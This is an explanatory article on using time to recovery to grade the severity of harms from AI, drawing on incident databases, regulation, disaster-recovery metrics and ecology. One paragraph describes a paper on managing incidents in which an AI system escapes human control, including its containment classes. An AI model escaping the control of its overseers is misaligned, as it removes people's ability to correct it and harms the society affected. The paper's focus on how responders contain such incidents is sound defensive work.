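# Time to recovery as a measure for grading AI harm severity

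## What severity scales measure and what recovery time adds

Time to recovery is the time from the onset of a harm until the harmed person, service or institution is back in its earlier condition. As a measure of harm from artificial intelligence, it could supplement the usual counts of deaths, injuries and money lost or, more ambitiously, become the main scale. For example, if an AI system wipes a company's customer records, most people would call it a nuisance if the company restores a backup by lunchtime, but the loss may put the company out of business if nobody kept a backup. Recovery time is still only a proposed basis for grading severity. The people who run AI incident databases and write AI rules mostly count other things and give reversibility and duration a smaller role.

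### Harm, incident, severity and baseline

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) defines harm as any adverse effect or damage to "individuals, groups, systems, or environments", whether or not anyone intended it, so a stolen password and a wrongful arrest both qualify. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly have led to such harm but has not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines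 incidents by their effects.

Severity is how bad a harm is once it has happened. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, expresses much the same idea with the phrase "magnitude or intensity of negative impacts". Likelihood is separate, though everyday talk of "risk" tends to blur the two. A chatbot is more likely to give the wrong opening hours for a shop than to help somebody build a weapon, but the second harm is far more severe. A risk tier is a defined level of risk that triggers set safeguards or restrictions, such as requiring a human to approve each decision.

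Measuring recovery time also requires a baseline, which is the condition to which people expect the harmed person, service or system to return. The baseline for a website is easy to state because the site was working before it went down. A person's baseline is harder to state, and some harms may not have one. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "standing conditions" for low-level harms spread over large populations "with no discrete onset, no point of resolution". The paper's main example is psychological harm from talking to chatbots. Nobody can say when to start measuring recovery time for that harm across a whole population.

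### What the usual scales count

Severity scales usually count deaths, injuries and money at or near the event. Perset and colleagues describe the OECD's reporting form, which has 29 criteria. One grades severity from hazard to disaster. Another, which is optional, quantifies harm by economic losses, deaths, injuries, the number of people or groups affected, and compensation. The form has a field for the date of first known occurrence but none for the date when the harm ended or the victims recovered. In the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers incidents from news reports, the severity field is "mostly related to physical harm". The MIT AI Incident Tracker is broader. It rates ten kinds of harm from 0 to 5 in the export that *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, also counts casualties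 and money. Gomez and colleagues report its thresholds as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion.

Counting this way has two advantages. A regulator may have only days to decide whether an incident is serious, which is enough time to count the injured and make a first estimate of the financial loss, but not to observe a recovery that takes five years. These figures also leave less room for argument than a judgement about whether someone's life is back to normal.

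The drawback is that harms without a large early count tend to score low. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but falls below both of SB 53's thresholds. They also ran ten AI incidents through their own escalation framework, a set of rules for deciding which incidents need an international response. Two of the ten were the mass production of non-consensual sexual images with the Grok image generator, at about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, and psychological harm among chatbot users. Neither reached Level 4, "severe", in any category of harm, because distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity did not match the descriptions on the scale. Recovery time might do better with the images, since each victim's condition can be compared before and after. It would do less for the chatbot case, for the reason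 already given.

### Two incidents with the same immediate loss

Incidents with invented numbers illustrate the difference. In the first, a bank's AI payments system wrongly debits 1,000 customers $2,000 each, $2 million in all, over twenty minutes. Other payments from those accounts then bounce until the bank suspends its overdraft limits two hours after the first debit. By the next morning the bank has returned the money and cancelled the fees, and the customers' finances are back to where they were before the fault.

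In the second case, an AI fraud detector at a benefits agency wrongly withholds $2,000 from each of 1,000 families, again $2 million in total. The agency switches the detector off after a day. By then the software has sent fraud flags to a credit bureau and a housing office, and both go on turning families away for three weeks, until the agency gets the flags withdrawn. The agency pays back the withheld money. Within six months, 800 of the families have caught up. The other 200 fell behind on rent and lost their homes, and five years later they are still in worse housing or still paying off debts from that month.

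These two incidents score the same on immediate financial loss and on the number of people or households directly hit. A scale of net loss after repayment is worse, because it scores both near zero. On time to recovery, the first incident scores one day and the second scores more than 1,825 days for a fifth of the families.

A money scale could also distinguish the two incidents, it seems, if it counted losses over a longer period. If each of the 200 families ends up $15,000 worse off through moving costs, interest and lost work, the second incident's total rises by $3 million to $5 million, compared with $2 million for the first. But somebody still has to decide when to stop counting, and the natural point is when the families have recovered, so the longer count also depends on recovery time.

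The ratio of 1,825 to 1 is also not obviously a better guide than the ratio of 5 to 2, because time alone does not measure how bad each day was or how many people lived through it. A small debt that lasts five years, for example, is not worse than a month in intensive care.

Whether duration should count towards severity depends partly on one's ethics. Khan and Prithula compare eleven ethical theories and find that duration matters a great deal under utilitarianism, because suffering adds up over time, but little under deontological ethics, which judges acts by duties. On the deontological view, reading somebody's medical file without permission is wrong however quickly the person recovers. Recovery time measures consequences, so a scale meant to grade how wrong an act is would need a different measure.

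### Duration, containment, recovery and reversibility

People often treat four separate questions as one: how long the incident lasts, how long containment takes, how long recovery takes, and whether recovery is possible at all. Containment is the point at which the harm stops growing. The invented incidents differ on all four questions.

| | Bank | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the incident (the AI system is doing the wrong thing) | 20 minutes | 1 day |
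| Time to containment | 2 hours | 3 weeks |
| Time to recovery | 1 day | Up to 6 months for 800 families; more than 5 years for 200 |
| Is recovery possible? | Yes | Yes for 800 families; unknown for 200 |

An agency spokesperson could truthfully tell the press that the fault lasted a day, and an engineer could report three weeks just as truthfully. People would learn little about the 200 families from either figure.

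Fast containment does not guarantee a faster recovery. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deals with incidents in which an AI system escapes the control of the people responsible for it, and treats containment and recovery as separate stages. At Class 0, the mildest class of containment, responders leave critical infrastructure largely alone, and recovery is relatively straightforward. At Classes 1 and 2 they restrict it, which would itself cause severe and possibly catastrophic damage that would grow the longer it took to neutralise the threat. A scale that rewarded only quick containment could therefore favour a response that leaves society with years of rebuilding, though that may still be the right response if the alternative is worse.

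AI researchers have most readily taken up the question of whether recovery is possible, probably because it has a yes-or-no answer. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of AI agents, systems that act through software tools such as email and file storage, on seven levels. A completed action that affects only the current user ranks one level higher if it is irreversible. Discarding a draft email and spending a month rebuilding a database would both count as reversal. Khan and Prithula treat irreversibility and duration as separate attributes that each add to severity. They rank financial harm last of eleven categories by irreversibility, since restitution, insurance or a new job can usually repair it, but they add that exclusion from the system can make it persist. The benefits families are in roughly that position, because they have not recovered even though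 recovery is possible.

Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four successive layers: containment, restoring control over the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring the state of society. The benefits agency could complete the first three within a month. Gomez and colleagues considered a separate criterion for the length of a disruption but folded it into severity and irreversibility because they judged that it bears on both. This is reasonable for a flowchart that must stay short, but it means that an assessor can finish without recording any length of time.

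### Grading past harm and setting limits in advance

Recovery time has two possible uses, with different requirements. The first is to grade a harm after it has happened, when its likelihood no longer matters. An assessor can wait and measure how long the people affected take to recover. The main difficulty is that the wait may be long, and at any given date some victims will not have recovered.

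The second use of recovery time is to set limits before harm occurs. This can mean placing an AI system in a risk tier according to how long its worst errors would take to repair, or setting an autonomy limit, which is a bound on what an AI agent may do without human approval. Recovery time then has to be estimated, because there is no harm yet to measure. An error in grading past harm makes the record wrong, but an over-optimistic estimate lets a system act unsupervised where it should not. A risk tier also has to reflect how likely the harm is, and recovery time measures only how severe it would be.

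*Can You Undo It?* (2026) is an example of the second use, though it uses reversibility instead of time. It describes software that sorts each action an agent proposes into one of five classes, R0 to R4, according to whether and how somebody can undo the effect. By default, the software asks for approval before any action in classes R2 to R4. The label does not make an action recoverable, so whoever deploys the agent has to supply the backups and recovery commands. The paper says that reversibility does not replace severity, because an action that somebody can later compensate for may "still cause serious harm, consume time or affect people" first.

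### The nearest precedent

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* seems to come closer than any other AI framework to making recovery its main scale. It dates from 2019 and governs the federal government's use of automated systems in decisions about people's rights, benefits and interests. The version in force in 2024 has four impact levels. Level I decisions often have impacts that are "reversible and brief". At Level II the impacts are likely reversible and short-term, at Level III difficult to reverse and ongoing, and at Level IV "irreversible and perpetual". The level determines which safeguards apply before any harm occurs. At Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision, and a Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. A 2024 edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment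 tool*, the questionnaire that assigns the level, describes the levels as "distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration".

A points score decided the level even then, although the official description sounds like a recovery scale, and recovery has since become a smaller part of that description. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of amendments, keeps the wording on reversibility and duration but adds the system's context and the sensitivity of its data. The May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Reversibility and duration fall under "impact", which is worth at most 52 points and also covers rights, health, economic interests and several other factors. A system that scored the maximum for impact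 and zero elsewhere would get 31 per cent and be placed in Level II, one level below where the 2024 directive requires a human to decide.

None of these AI schemes uses time to recovery as its main scale, though others may. Gomez and colleagues compared 27 candidate criteria from AI regulation, incident databases and other fields, and found that recoverability is used in health, cybersecurity and finance but is "not yet operationalised as a standalone AI escalation criterion". The Canadian levels have no units, and the directive does not specify how many days an impact can last and still count as brief.

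## Timing a recovery and adding up the loss

Most of the vocabulary for timing a recovery comes from disaster recovery, the part of computing that deals with outages. Planners set targets for how long an outage may last, and engineers measure afterwards how long it did last. People confuse the two numbers because their names are similar, but a company with a four-hour target can have a record of two-day outages.

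### Setting targets in advance

Planning starts with a business impact analysis, a study of how the effects of an outage on an organisation grow over time. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) describes how US federal agencies should do one. A planner first works out which of the agency's processes depend on a system, and how long each could stop before the agency could no longer do its job. The planner then lists the staff, equipment and data the agency would need to start again, and decides what to restore first. In the guide's made-up example, an agency can go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 36 without answering inquiries.

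Each of those limits is a maximum tolerable downtime (MTD), the longest process outage that the system's owner is willing to accept. ISO 22301, the international standard on business continuity, uses the term "maximum tolerable period of disruption" for much the same thing. Mid Sussex District Council's *Business Continuity Policy* gives the standard's definition as the time it would take for an outage's adverse effects to become unacceptable.

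The recovery time objective (RTO) is the target time for getting the system itself running again. Swanson and colleagues explain that it normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff still have to catch up on the work they missed during the outage. If invoices can wait 72 hours and clerks need 20 hours to clear the backlog, the system has to be back within 52 hours.

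The recovery point objective (RPO) is the point before an outage to which an organisation must be able to restore its records. If the RPO is four hours, an outage at noon should not destroy any records from before 08:00. Swanson and colleagues leave the RPO out of the maximum tolerable downtime because it measures how much data loss a process can tolerate. In practice the two are connected, since somebody usually has to spend time re-entering the lost records.

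Shorter targets cost more. An organisation can keep a live copy of its system and switch over almost at once, or it can save money by restoring from tape and wait longer. The guide advises planners to plot the cost of an outage and the cost of recovery against time and choose the point where the curves cross. (Strictly, the total is lowest where one more hour of outage would cost as much as it saves on recovery, which need not be where the curves cross.)

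A bigger problem for grading harm is that both curves show only the organisation's own costs. A benefits agency might reasonably decide it can tolerate a week without its payments system, even though a family with rent due on Friday can't wait that long to be paid.

UK financial regulators ask firms to consider the effects of disruption outside the firm. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint paper with the country's two other main financial regulators, concerns "impact tolerances" for important services. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, defines an impact tolerance as the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important service. Every tolerance must include a length of time, and a firm can add other measures, such as the number of interrupted payments. A firm can find the limit by imagining the service unavailable for a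 day, then for longer periods. If it judges that five days would put the UK's financial stability at risk, it must set its tolerance within five days. Its recovery time and recovery point objectives must fit within that tolerance.

An impact tolerance limits only severity, because firms have to assume that the disruption will happen and ignore its cause, its probability and how often it might recur. Factors other than time also matter. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that continuing a service can do more damage than suspending it, for example when the firm cannot trust the underlying data. Similarly, switching off an AI system that is giving wrong answers may end the harm sooner, even though it lengthens the outage.

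The Financial Conduct Authority, the third regulator, has its own version of the policy, which looks at harm to consumers. Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025) draws on it for a scale that insurers can use. The scale classes a problem as inconvenience if it is short-term and the firm has put things right. Harm includes "protracted disruption that has been or can be resolved". The scale therefore uses both recoverability and duration, but it gives no length of time for "protracted".

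### One incident and several recovery times

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to manage its appointments. The last good backup of the booking system is from 02:00 on Monday. At 09:00 the agent starts overwriting appointments with wrong ones, and a receptionist notices at 11:00. At 12:00 the IT staff cut off the agent's access and take the booking system offline. They restore it from the backup by 17:00. Bookings made since 02:00 are missing from the backup, and the staff finish re-entering them at 17:00 on Wednesday.

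| What somebody could measure | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Records lost from before the fault | Mon 02:00 to 09:00 | 7 hours' worth |
| Detection delay | Mon 09:00 to 11:00 | 2 hours |
| Time to containment | Mon 09:00 to 12:00 | 3 hours |
| Time the system was offline | Mon 12:00 to 17:00 | 5 hours |
| Time from detection to restored service | Mon 11:00 to 17:00 | 6 hours |
| Time from onset to restored service | Mon 09:00 to 17:00 | 8 hours |
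| Time from onset to restored records | Mon 09:00 to Wed 17:00 | 56 hours |

Suppose the clinic had set a recovery time objective of 10 hours, a recovery point objective of 4 hours and a maximum tolerable downtime of 24 hours. It meets the first target because service is back after 8 hours. It misses the second by 3 hours, a likely result because a clinic that backs up once a night can lose almost a day of records. Whether it meets the third depends on what counts as the end of the outage. The clinic meets it with 16 hours to spare if it can book patients properly from 17:00 on Monday. But if the missing bookings lead to double-booked doctors, the outage of the booking process lasts 56 hours and the clinic misses the target.

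The usual summary of measured results is mean time to repair (MTTR), the average over many incidents, but the R has several meanings. *What is MTTR?* (Brown, 2026) lists four. Time to repair covers only the work of fixing the fault. Time to recovery runs from the start of the incident until service is back, while time to respond runs from the alert until someone begins work. Time to resolve runs until someone has fixed the underlying cause, which for the clinic might mean waiting weeks for the agent's developer. In Brown's example, an incident has a response time of 5 minutes and a resolution time of 4 hours, and a team could truthfully report either as its MTTR.

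Brown measures recovery time from the start of the incident, but *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) measures it from detection and reports the detection delay separately. On that definition, the clinic's recovery time is 6 hours. This is fine as long as both figures appear together, but a team that reports only the time from detection can improve its score by noticing the incident late. If the receptionist had noticed at 16:00 and the IT staff had restored the system by 19:00, the recovery time would have halved to 3 hours, although patients would have waited two hours longer.

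The end point is at least as important. GitLab, a software company, measures the time to mitigation, and its *Incident Metrics* sets a target of under 30 minutes. This is a sensible target for engineers because mitigation is the part they control. *Service Health Engineering for Distributed Systems* (2026) uses a wider measure, "customer impact time", which continues until any backlog is cleared, even if every component is working again. The clinic's figure would then be nearer to 56 hours than to 8.

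But 56 hours is only the clinic's recovery time. A patient who missed an urgent scan on Monday because of a wrong appointment may not have recovered by the time the bookings are back to normal. Grading the severity of the harm requires measuring the time from onset until the harmed person has recovered. The other intervals help explain why recovery took so long.

### Adding up the shortfall

Recovery is usually gradual, but all these measures treat it as happening at a single moment. ISO 22301 allows for gradual recovery with a minimum level of service that an organisation considers acceptable during a disruption, so a system can count as recovered at 60 per cent of its normal capacity. Two recoveries that take the same time can therefore involve very different losses.

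Michel Bruneau and colleagues, a group of earthquake researchers, offered a way to handle this in 2003. Let Q(t) be the quality of a service at time t, as a percentage of its normal level. The loss from an earthquake is the shortfall from 100 per cent, added up from the moment of the damage (t₀) until full recovery (t₁):

loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

The cumulative loss is the area on a graph between the normal level and the recovery curve. If quality drops suddenly and then climbs back in a straight line, the area is a triangle, hence the name "resilience triangle". If time is in days, the unit is the percent-day, which is the loss of 1 per cent of normal service for one day.

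If a service drops by 60 per cent and recovers linearly over 10 days, its cumulative loss is half of 60 × 10, or 300 percent-days. A second service that drops by only 10 per cent but takes 90 days to recover, also linearly, loses half of 10 × 90, or 450 percent-days. The first incident is six times as bad by depth, but the second is nine times as bad by time to recovery and one and a half times as bad by cumulative loss.

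That last comparison depends on the shape of the recovery. If the first service had stayed 60 per cent down for the full 10 days and then returned all at once, it would have lost 600 percent-days, more than the second. An assessor who knows only the depth of the drop and the date of recovery cannot tell which incident caused the greater loss.

The choice of threshold can also change which harm ranks as more severe. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* defines downtime as the time performance spends below an acceptable level. If that level is 80 per cent of normal, the first service is down for about 6.7 days and the second is never down. If it is 95 per cent, the first is down for about 9 days and the second for about 45. Downtime statistics can therefore leave out long, shallow harms entirely, depending on a threshold that somebody chose for other reasons.

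Cumulative loss has its own weakness because it treats depth and time as interchangeable. Losing 60 per cent of a hospital's beds for a day counts the same as losing 1 per cent for 60 days, but people would probably die in the first case and hardly notice the second. Deep losses can be given more weight, for example by squaring the shortfall before adding it up. The first service then scores 12,000 and the second 3,000, so the order reverses again. There may be good reasons to weight losses like this, but they have to come from knowledge of the service, since the mathematics gives no reason to choose one power over another.

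The sum helps to compare the invented bank and benefits agency, where the ratio was 1,825 to 1 on time to recovery but only 5 to 2 on money. If the 200 families who lost their homes live 10 per cent below their earlier standard for five years, their combined loss is equivalent to 36,500 days of total loss for one family. If the bank's 1,000 customers were 20 per cent worse off for one day, their combined loss is equivalent to 200 days. The agency's error is then about 180 times as bad as the bank's, even without counting the other 800 families. The two percentages are guesses that would need to be defended. Calculating the sum takes more work than finding the date of recovery, but it brings the depth of the harm and the number of people into the grade. For families who have still not recovered, the total is a minimum.

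### Discounting later losses

Environmental agencies have long used a similar sum to decide what polluters owe. The method, habitat equivalency analysis, is standard in the United States after oil spills, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration did much to develop it. Its main addition is a discount rate, usually 3 per cent a year, which makes a loss count for less the later it occurs. If an area of A acres provides a fraction s(t) of its normal services in year t, and the discount rate is r, then

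discounted loss = ∫ A × (1 − s(t)) × (1 + r)^(−t) dt

Practitioners usually add up the loss year by year. If a spill halves the services of a 100-acre marsh, which then recovers linearly over 10 years, the undiscounted loss is 250 acre-years. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, it is about 227. The polluter then has to create enough new habitat to provide the same discounted amount. If each new acre would provide 10 discounted acre-years over its life, the polluter owes about 23 acres. The polluter owes this habitat even if the old marsh recovers completely, because the public lost some of its services in the meantime. A severity scale based only on whether a harm is reversible would not count that interim loss.

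Discounting matters little for harms that last days or months, but a great deal for very long ones. It would lower the 450 percent-days of the earlier example by only about one. Without discounting, the permanent loss of one acre adds up to infinity. Discounted at 3 per cent, it comes to about 34 acre-years, a finite figure that a court can use. But the loss of the same acre for a century comes to about 32, so a severity scale that discounted at this rate would hardly distinguish a harm that lasts a hundred years from one that never ends. Whether to discount harm to people at all is also disputed.

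Substitution is the other assumption that is hard to apply to people. A new marsh nearby can feed roughly the same birds as the old one, but housing a different family does not compensate the family who lost their home. So for most harms to individuals, only the loss side of the calculation is usable.

### Why mean time to repair misleads

The measures so far describe single incidents. To find out whether they are getting better at recovery, organisations usually use MTTR. The measure comes from manufacturing, where the same parts broke in the same ways and took a predictable time to fix, as Courtney Nash explains in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*. Software incidents vary much more. Nash started the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public reports on software failures. Its 2021 report covered 1,803 incident reports from 598 organisations, and ITOps Times noted that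 companies had resolved over half of incidents in under two hours. The rest form a long tail. In *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) gives the example of Wistia, a video company whose quarter looked dreadful because it had spent 116 hours updating some logs, a delay that did not worry the company much.

In data like these, hardly any incidents are close to the mean. Brown's example has three incidents, of 20, 45 and 250 minutes. The mean is 105 minutes and the median, or middle value, is 45.

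*Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report by Davidovič, tested whether mean time to recovery (MTTR) could show an improvement. The data came from three companies, with 350, 798 and 2,186 incidents according to Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022). In repeated simulations, Davidovič split the incidents into two groups, shortened every incident in one group, and compared the two means. A good measure would have detected the improvement nearly every time. Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and reports that in both studies MTTR got worse in about a third of the runs. Davidovič concludes that such averages are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis".

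Suppose the standard deviation of incident durations is three times their mean, which is plausible for data with a long tail. If a company makes all its incidents 10 per cent shorter and compares 100 incidents from before the change with 100 from after it, a rough calculation gives about a 40 per cent chance that the mean goes up anyway. With 1,000 incidents on each side the chance is still about 22 per cent, and it falls below 1 per cent only with about 10,000 on each side.

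The VOID team also tried a 10 per cent cut and, according to the security news site CSO, concluded that it produced no reliable fall in MTTR at any sample size. Nash later gave a slightly milder account, in which one company with thousands of incidents came close to a usable signal, though it was still sometimes wrong. Any one organisation is likely to have dozens of serious AI incidents at most, so a falling average would be very weak evidence that its recoveries had improved.

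MTTR is still in use despite these criticisms. In a podcast from Google (2026), two engineers complained that a keynote at a reliability conference had brought it back. Brown would keep it as a coarse signal if teams split it by severity, report the median alongside it and judge it over quarters instead of weeks. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, narrowed its own measure in 2023 to recovery from failed software releases that need immediate attention, which at least makes it clear when to start timing.

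Nash would rather have companies study their incidents in depth. For managers who want numbers, Nash suggests counting the people, teams and tools involved in each incident, the staff who read the reports afterwards, and near misses. The VOID team also recommends service level objectives, which are commitments about the quality of service users receive. The team concedes that these are only backward-looking and leave out many near misses, and that people disagree about what a near miss is. Apart from service level objectives and customer feedback, these alternatives measure how an organisation responds and learns. They are probably better than MTTR for that purpose, but the number of engineers on a call is a poor measure of how badly customers suffered.

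The long tail of recovery times makes an average too noisy. Using the median or another percentile avoids this problem, but it also suits engineers better than victims. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) uses percentiles for the systems that run AI models for users. Engineers mitigated three quarters of incidents within about 32 hours in April 2025 and within about 49 hours in May. The paper stops at the 75th percentile because extreme outliers are less useful in day-to-day operations. In the benefits case, 80 per cent of the families recovered within six months, so both the median and the 75th percentile would leave out the 200 families who lost their homes, even though the tail may account for most of the harm.

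Long recoveries can also delay other people's. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) makes this point about repair robots in space, using a standard formula for queues. If a single repair team is busy a fraction ρ of the time, and repairs take a mean time T with a standard deviation of c × T, then

average wait before a repair starts = ρ × T × (1 + c²) / (2 × (1 − ρ))

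If a repair team is busy half the time and the mean repair takes one day, the average wait is half a day when every repair takes exactly a day. If the standard deviation is three days, the average wait is five days, although the mean repair time has not changed. An agency with one small team to correct wrongful fraud flags could have this problem, because a few difficult cases would hold up the easy ones. The paper adds that tasks nobody finishes may drop out of the data, which makes the mean repair time look shorter than it should.

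Across about 7,000 incidents with a severity rating, Nash found no correlation between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was, apart from tiny effects at two companies. The ratings mostly came from companies' own status pages, and the durations measured how long the incidents lasted, not how long customers took to recover. Companies also presumably put more people on their worst incidents, which would shorten them and hide any link. The finding is good evidence against using the length of an outage as a stand-in for severity, but it does not settle whether the affected people's recovery time would work better, because status pages do not record it.

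## Return time and tipping points in ecology

Since at least the 1970s, ecologists have studied two questions that timing a recovery does not answer: why it was slow, and why some harms persist after their cause has gone. They have worked mostly on lakes, fisheries, forests and grasslands. Their research gives a simple formula for recovery time and good reasons not to trust it after a large shock.

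### Two meanings of resilience

Ecologists use "resilience" to mean either how fast a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance or how large a disturbance it can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, called the first property "stability" and kept "resilience" for the second, but other ecologists used the words differently. Pimm (1984), in *The complexity and stability of ecosystems*, blamed the many meanings of "stability" for confusion over whether complex ecosystems are more stable than simple ones. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, called the speed of return "engineering resilience" and the size of the disturbance a system can absorb "ecological resilience".

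How steady a system is doesn't show whether it can survive a shock. In eastern Canada, an insect, the spruce budworm, is very rare for decades and then multiplies until it destroys most of the mature fir trees. The forest is far from a steady state, yet the insect and the trees have both survived six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Some African grasslands show the opposite pattern. Under steady, moderate grazing by cattle, productive grasses crowd out the deep-rooted ones that survive drought. The land yields more for a while, until a drought it would once have withstood turns it into scrub.

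Time to recovery measures engineering resilience. Holling accepts return time as a measure when a system has only one stable state, but considers it short-sighted for ecosystems, which can have several.

### The return-rate formula

The simplest model of recovery has one stable state. Let x be the shortfall from baseline and λ the return rate, the share of the remaining shortfall that the system makes up per unit of time. Then

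dx/dt = −λx

If the shortfall starts at x₀, the solution is x(t) = x₀ × e^(−λt). The system is 95 per cent recovered when a twentieth of the original shortfall remains, so e^(−λt) = 1/20, which gives

time to 95 per cent recovery = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

Reaching 95 per cent recovery takes 6 years at a return rate of 0.5 per year and 60 years at a rate of 0.05 per year.

In this model the shortfall shrinks but never reaches zero, so someone has to decide how much recovery is enough. Raising the standard from 95 to 99 per cent lengthens the recovery times from 6 years to about 9 and from 60 years to about 92.

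The formula does not include the size of the shock. If λ is 0.5, a fishery that loses 10 per cent of its stock and one that loses 60 per cent both regain 95 per cent of what they lost in 6 years. Their cumulative losses (x₀/λ) are 20 and 120 percent-years. If recovery instead means getting within 5 per cent of the baseline, the first fishery takes 1.4 years and the second takes 5. An assessor who reports "95 per cent recovery" should state whether that means 95 per cent of the loss or 95 per cent of the baseline.

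### Large shocks

*Return times and resilience* shows that the independence from shock size is a peculiarity of the linear model. In general it holds only for very small disturbances. Suppose there is a tipping point at a shortfall of K, beyond which the system moves further from its baseline instead of returning. A simple equation with this property is

dx/dt = −λx × (1 − x/K)

Solving it for the time to 95 per cent recovery gives

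[ln 20 + ln((K − 0.05x₀)/(K − x₀))] / λ

The first term is the old formula. The second term is small for small shocks and grows without limit as x₀ approaches K. If λ is 0.5 per year and the tipping point is a 50 per cent loss, recovery takes 6.4 years after a loss of 10 per cent and 9.1 years after a loss of 40 per cent. It takes 13.7 years after a loss of 49 per cent, and the system never recovers from a loss of 51 per cent.

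A long recovery can therefore mean that the system is always slow, or that it is normally quick but came close to its tipping point. In the records, the 13.7-year recovery in the example would look the same as recovery from a small shock in a system with a return rate of 0.22. Someone who had seen only small shocks would have predicted a recovery time of about 6 years for all of these losses, including the one from which the system never recovered. *Return times and resilience* warns against this extrapolation, because if surviving small shocks guaranteed surviving large ones, nobody would need to take precautions.

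### Hysteresis in a lake

Shallow lakes are the best-known example of a system with two stable states, in this case clear and cloudy water. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how each state sustains itself. In clear water, plants grow on the lake bed, hold down the sediment and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae, which keeps the water clear. If farms and sewage works add too many nutrients, algae cloud the water and the plants die for lack of light. Fish then stir up the bare mud and eat the animals that would have controlled the algae, so the water stays cloudy.

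Their minimal model describes the change in cloudiness, x, as

dx/dt = a − bx + r × x^p/(x^p + h^p)

Here a is the inflow of nutrients, b is the rate at which the lake clears itself, and the last term is the extra cloudiness that the lake generates once x passes a threshold near h. The power p sets how abruptly this extra cloudiness increases around the threshold.

Suppose b, r and h are all 1 and p is 8. As a rises, the lake stays fairly clear until a reaches about 0.66, when x jumps from 0.77 to about 1.64. The water then clears only when a falls below about 0.39. This difference between the paths of collapse and recovery is called hysteresis. When a is 0.5, x can settle at 0.50 or 1.45, depending on the lake's history, so a manager who restored the old inflow of 0.5 after a collapse could wait indefinitely for the water to clear.

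Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands seems to have behaved this way. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, analysed some 30 years of its records. The lake lost its clear water in the late 1960s, at phosphorus levels above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and regained it only below 0.10. In 1979 the authorities cut the flow of phosphorus into the lake by about two thirds. The algae soon declined, but the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up the mud. Plants later returned to the shallows, and from 1993 commercial fishing removed much of the bream. The whole lake was clear from 1996. Counting from about 1970, recovery took roughly 26 years, 17 of them after the authorities had dealt with the original cause.

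Ibelings and colleagues concede that field data alone cannot prove causation, and other researchers dispute the general theory of alternative stable states. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, reject it as an explanation of how algae in shallow lakes change over the long term. A slow recovery does not prove that a lake has two stable states, since a lake with only one could also take decades to recover.

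A lake that is merely slow to recover will do so if left alone, but waiting will not restore a lake in a second stable state, though a brief intervention might. Scheffer and colleagues report whole-lake experiments in which removing most of the fish once, as "shock therapy", made the water permanently clear, provided that nutrient levels were not too high. The recovery time of such a lake therefore depends on whether people intervene.

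### Slower recovery as a warning

The lake model also shows how recovery from small shocks changes as a tipping point approaches. Near a stable state, λ equals b minus the slope of the last term, and that slope gets steeper as a rises. With the same values as before, and time in years:

| Nutrient inflow (a) | Resting cloudiness (x) | Time to 95 per cent recovery from a small shock |
|---|---|---|
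| 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.0 years |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 years |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 4.1 years |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 8.6 years |
| 0.659 | 0.75 | 25 years |

Between the third row and the last, the water gets only about a fifth cloudier, but recovery takes six times as long. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. It should be detectable even without a deliberate disturbance, because ordinary weather constantly causes small shocks. When these shocks take longer to fade, their effects overlap, so the fluctuations get larger and each day's reading resembles the previous day's more closely (a rise in autocorrelation).

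Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, tested the idea on baker's yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell and share the product, so a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one and can die out. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population, such as 1 part in 750, into fresh food. Moving a smaller fraction had the same effect as a higher death rate. They found the tipping point directly by repeating this at eight dilutions. At dilutions between about 500-fold and 1,600-fold, a population survived if it started dense enough and otherwise died out. Above that range, every population collapsed.

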